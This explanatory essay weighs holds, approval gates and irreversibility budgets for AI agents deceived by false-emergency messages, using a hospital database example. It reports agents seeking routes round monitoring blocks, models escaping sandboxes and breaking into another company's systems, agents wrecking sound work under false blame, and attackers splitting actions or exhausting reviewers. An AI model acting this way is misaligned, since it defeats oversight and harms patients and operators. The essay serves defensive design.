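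Suppose an AI agent looks after a hospital's computer systems. At two in the morning, it reads an email that appears to come from the pharmacy. According to the email, a corrupted database is sending wrong doses to the drip pumps, and a patient will die unless the agent erases the database and its backups now. In fact the database is fine, and the sender wants to destroy it.

### Would an hour's wait help?

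A frightened pharmacist who got that email might see its flaws an hour later. But a language model's next step depends on its context, the text it has at that moment. If the agent waits an hour and rereads the email, its context will be the same except perhaps for the time, so it will probably make the same decision.

Waiting could even make things worse. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes urgent wording in a prompt from pressure that builds up during a task as the permitted ways of finishing it become slow, difficult or impossible. A hold slows the permitted way, so it could add to the second kind of pressure. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that when monitoring software blocks a single action, agents keep searching for ways around the block. The hospital's agent might try to disable the database by another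 route that had no hold on it.

The closest equivalent to someone who has cooled off is a reviewer who hasn't read the email and so can't be swayed by it. The hospital could give a second model, or a person, only the proposed action and the current pump readings. But without a reason for the deletion, the reviewer would probably refuse in a real emergency too, and if the first agent supplied the reason, it would pass on the false story. Nobody seems to have tested whether a fresh reviewer resists false emergencies better than the original agent does.

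### Information, outsiders and repeated attempts

New information should help an agent as much as it helps a person. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent models in the coding tool Claude Code on 365 tasks in which a message or document falsely attributed a later problem to correct work. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault and asked the agent to fix it. The agent found that it had no replacement certificate and recognized that removing the existing one would cut off secure access to the site, but removed it anyway. The information needed to settle the matter was on the certificate provider's dashboard, which the agent couldn't open.

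The model that did worst on this measure damaged correct work in 60 percent of its runs, and stronger models often damaged work after finding evidence that it was sound. More time to reread their files would probably not have helped them. Mao and colleagues say the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. A delay gives the answer time to arrive. An automatic gate cut the resulting harm by 74 percent, but it relied on live signals from the test, which a hospital might not have. The tasks also concern blame more than danger to life, so the hospital's agent might do better or worse.

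*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a rule for when an agent may act. Every claim that the action depends on must meet one of three conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

- the agent has seen for itself that the claim is true;
- the user has settled the question or expressly authorized the action;
- the agent has told the user about the claim while the action can still be undone.

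The last condition works like a cooling-off period, and it doesn't help once the database and its backups are gone. The hospital's agent would have to check the pumps or ask someone.

What the agent asks also matters. A test payment can confirm that money reaches the intended recipient, but Carol Ann Moritz's callers would also have confirmed that theirs had arrived. The hospital needs to know whether the doses are wrong, which a nurse on the ward can check in a minute or two.

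Outside checks therefore apply to AI agents too, with one advantage over banks' checks. Moritz's bank couldn't hear what her callers had told her, but the hospital can keep a copy of the email and show it to whoever reviews the request. The reviewer still has to look for the right evidence. In a controlled study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks that couldn't reveal them.

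The effect on the attacker is the least certain of the four. A romance scammer spends weeks on each victim and loses that work if a hold saves the victim. Someone attacking an agent can reword an email and send it again with little effort. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 50 chance of getting past the review, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The hospital could reduce that chance by treating similar requests as one case, so that the reviewer sees the earlier refusals. It could also block the account that sent them, but this deters the attacker only if he can't easily open another.

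### When approval becomes routine

A buyer who does nothing during a cooling-off period is left with the purchase, even if she regrets it. An approval gate removes that problem because nothing happens until someone agrees, but agreeing is then the easiest option. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention.

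Reviewers also run out of time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items to review, multiplied by the time each needs, must not exceed the time the reviewers have. If the hospital's engineer gets 60 requests during a night shift and a proper check takes ten minutes, she needs ten hours, so she will either fall behind or check less carefully. The paper cites patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents after promotions that cut their time for each application.

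More review can make a system less safe. Turan (2026) shows this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with a simulation of 125 proposed actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity, then becomes less reliable with each further request. When her capacity was 25 requests and she had to review all 125 actions, she and the software together let through 57 percent of the dangerous ones. When the software sent her only the 64 percent of actions it rated riskiest, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through, even though she never reviewed some of them.

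An attacker can tire the reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40 percent chance of success if the software sent 88 percent of routine actions for review. If it sent 26 percent, the attacker's chance stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions had been added. These figures depend on Turan's assumptions about how people tire, and real reviewers might tire differently.

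The numbers at AI companies are far larger. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitoring software at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week and that people read about 50 of them. At that pace, 5,000 flags from a single incident would take 100 weeks to read. The company could presumably read them faster in an emergency, but it is unclear whether that would be fast enough.

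*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that maximum, the organization should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A plain delay is useful here because it gives the reviewer time to keep up, even if it doesn't improve the agent's judgment.

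Reid and colleagues also suggest slipping requests known to be bad into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly project pictures of imaginary weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test like this for the people who review what AI companies' monitoring software flags. Such a test might overstate how well these reviewers perform, since they may be more careful if they suspect a test.

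### Small steps, false summaries and waivers

If the hospital delays any deletion of more than 1,000 records, the attacker can ask the agent to delete 900 at a time, much as fraudsters split a large transfer into smaller ones. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for controlling military agents, addresses this with an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). Once the agent's total score reaches a set limit, it needs a person's permission to continue.

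If each deletion of 900 records scores 0.2 and the limit is 1, the agent has to stop after five deletions, with 4,500 records gone. A bank does much the same when it adds up a customer's payments to one recipient. The hospital would need one limit shared by all the agents that can reach the database, because otherwise the attacker could divide the deletions among them. Somebody also has to set the scores, and if an action's score is too low, an agent could repeat it many times before anyone noticed.

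A coached bank customer gives the bank the fraudster's story as her own. A deceived agent can do the same in its summary for the reviewer, such as "Pharmacy confirms database is corrupted; deletion needed to protect patient." Nobody at the pharmacy has confirmed anything, but the reviewer can't tell that from the summary. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a short summary can hide the decisive step in a long task, and that the same system may take an action and write the explanation and the check that justify it.

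The way an agent presents a choice easily sways people. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favor. The reviewer should therefore see a record that the agent can't edit, showing the original email, where it came from and what the agent did next. If she has time to read it, she has more evidence than a bank clerk who questions a coached customer.

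Emergency waivers are more dangerous for agents than for doorstep buyers. If the hospital's hold has an exception for danger to life, the attacker will claim danger to life in his first email. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a related weakness. If an agent responds more readily when something seems urgent, an attacker can exaggerate the urgency. In the paper's design, urgency only makes the agent consider a response, and it may still decide to wait, whereas a waiver would let the action through.

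A written statement, which the American doorstep rule requires, would give no protection here, because a language model can write a convincing description of any emergency in seconds. The rule's other conditions are more useful. One is that the buyer must have made the first contact. Similarly, the hospital could ignore any claim of an emergency that reached the agent from outside until a member of staff had confirmed it. Another is that the emergency must be real, which somebody other than the agent would have to check.

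### Three objections to making agents wait

Sometimes the emergency is real, and an agent that waits for permission lets someone come to harm. *ContextAdapt* (2026), a set of test cases for language models, includes a solicitor whose client is unconscious in the hospital on the day of a filing deadline. The solicitor has standing authority, and the filing clearly protects the client, so the expected answer is to file. In a companion case, the client has missed two calls but there is no deadline, and the expected answer is to keep trying to reach him.

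The solicitor in the first case has verified the facts and already has authority to take an uncontroversial step. The hospital's agent has not verified the facts behind the deletion and has no authority to carry it out. But the hospital could authorize it in advance to take certain protective steps, such as cutting the link between the database and the pumps while nurses set the doses by hand.

Defenders against computer attacks may have only minutes. If an intruder is copying patient files, an agent that waits for an engineer to wake up may act too late. A recent incident at OpenAI gives an idea of how quickly people respond, although it involved a model that misbehaved, not an agent defending a network. In September 2026, a model in training found a way onto the internet. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI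 stopped the training run only after two and a half hours, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

A few hours may still be soon enough. Earlier in 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the records through its improved monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a new kind of attack.

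Even quick reviews take time when there are many of them. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80 percent of their time idle, waiting for a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that too much oversight reduces the benefit of delegating work. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own needed people to review 39.2 percent and 29.6 percent of their work to reach the same 76 percent reliability. If an agent's owner has to check a third of what it does, she may prefer to do the work herself.

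### A narrower hold

A hold is much easier to tolerate if it applies only to irreversible actions. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) lists four possible timings for an agent's action: immediately, after a fixed wait, after a wait calculated from some measure, or after another party acknowledges it. The hospital could allow reversible actions immediately and require acknowledgment before all others.

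The hospital could start from a definition in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) to decide which actions are reversible. The definition covers actions that change something outside the agent, such as a ledger, a database or another person's inbox, and that the agent can't freely and immediately reverse by itself. Planning and drafting don't count, but every email the agent sends does, so the hospital would have to narrow the list further, perhaps by exempting routine messages to its own staff.

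Changes to the hospital's own files can come off the list if the system takes snapshots like those in Parallax, but Fokou recommends keeping human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Deleting backups also belongs on the list, since nobody can restore them.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction in a long task. For instance, if an agent deletes the old database before testing the new one, it can't go back if the new one fails. The hold therefore has to come before such a step, even if the step looks routine. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes a similar approach to code written by an agent that might be working against its developers. It requires the code to pass a review before it is used, because shutting down the agent after detection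 could be too late.

The agent should be able to alert the night nurse and the on-call engineer without delay, at numbers the hospital chose in advance. These people are like the trusted contacts that American investors name for their brokers. Messages to anyone else still have to wait, because an agent that could send an "alert" to any address might send patient records to a stranger. Reports to the police also have to wait, because they can seriously harm an innocent person.

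If nobody responds, the hold should end in refusal. *Time-Delayed Execution* recommends a countdown with the opposite default, where the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it. That suits an office worker who notices a mistake just after clicking "send". But if the countdown ran at two in the morning with nobody watching, the hospital would lose its database.

Refusal also has to be the default when the safeguard itself fails. The security company Arcjet's *AI agent security* warns developers that one of the company's checks returns "allow" if it can't finish evaluating a request. When an agent issues refunds, it tells them to treat an unfinished check as a refusal. Otherwise, an attacker could get a request through by overloading the check.

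In the hospital, the agent would alert the nurse and the engineer and cut the link to the pumps at once. Software outside the agent would hold the deletion. The nurse would find the doses correct, and the engineer would refuse the deletion and reconnect the pumps. If neither answered, the pumps would stay disconnected, but the hospital would still have its data.

### How often must the alarm be false?

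The break-even rule for payment holds can also apply to the agent's alarms. Suppose acting on a false alarm does 100 units of harm and a hold prevents this in 80 percent of cases. If waiting in a real emergency does 5 units of harm, a hold reduces total harm on average once more than about 6 percent of alarms are false. If waiting does 100 units of harm, that threshold rises to about 56 percent.

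For example, suppose that 10 alarms out of 100 are false. The hold stops eight and prevents a loss of 800 units. If each of the 90 real emergencies loses 5 units by waiting, the total loss from waiting is 450, so the hold is worthwhile. If each loses 100 units, the total is 9,000, and the hospital would do much better to let the agent act without the hold.

The table adds a tired reviewer who catches only one false alarm in five.

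| Cost of waiting in a real emergency | Break-even share of false alarms if the hold stops 80% | Break-even share if it stops 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 6% | 20% |
| 100 units | 56% | 83% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the immediate, reversible steps matter. If cutting the link to the pumps protects the patient, waiting to erase the database does very little harm, and a hold makes sense even when most alarms are real. But if the agent can do nothing useful until the hold ends, the same hold may lead to deaths.

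How likely an alarm is to be false also depends on where it comes from. Anyone can send the hospital an email, so an emailed alarm is more likely to be false than one from a pump sensor. The hospital might reasonably trust the sensor more, as long as outsiders can't tamper with it, but that trust would give attackers a strong reason to try.

### What a narrow hold leaves unsolved

An attacker may be satisfied with the reversible step. If he wants to disrupt the hospital, he gains each time the agent responds to a false alarm by disconnecting the pumps and nurses have to set doses by hand. The hospital could limit how often the agent may do this without permission, but a real fault might occur just after the agent had reached the limit.

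People may also disagree about what belongs on the list. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three roles. It rated 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the model did across roles. A pragmatic developer's shorter list leaves more actions that a false story can trigger immediately, while a cautious developer's longer list takes up more of the reviewer's time.

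The hardest cases are real emergencies in which only an irreversible action would work and nobody answers. If the agent refuses by default, the harm that the email warned about happens. The hospital can put a second person on call, or authorize the agent in advance to act in a few precisely defined situations if instruments that outsiders can't reach confirm the danger. But it can't foresee every emergency, and if it lets the agent judge the rest alone, an attacker only has to invent a convincing one.
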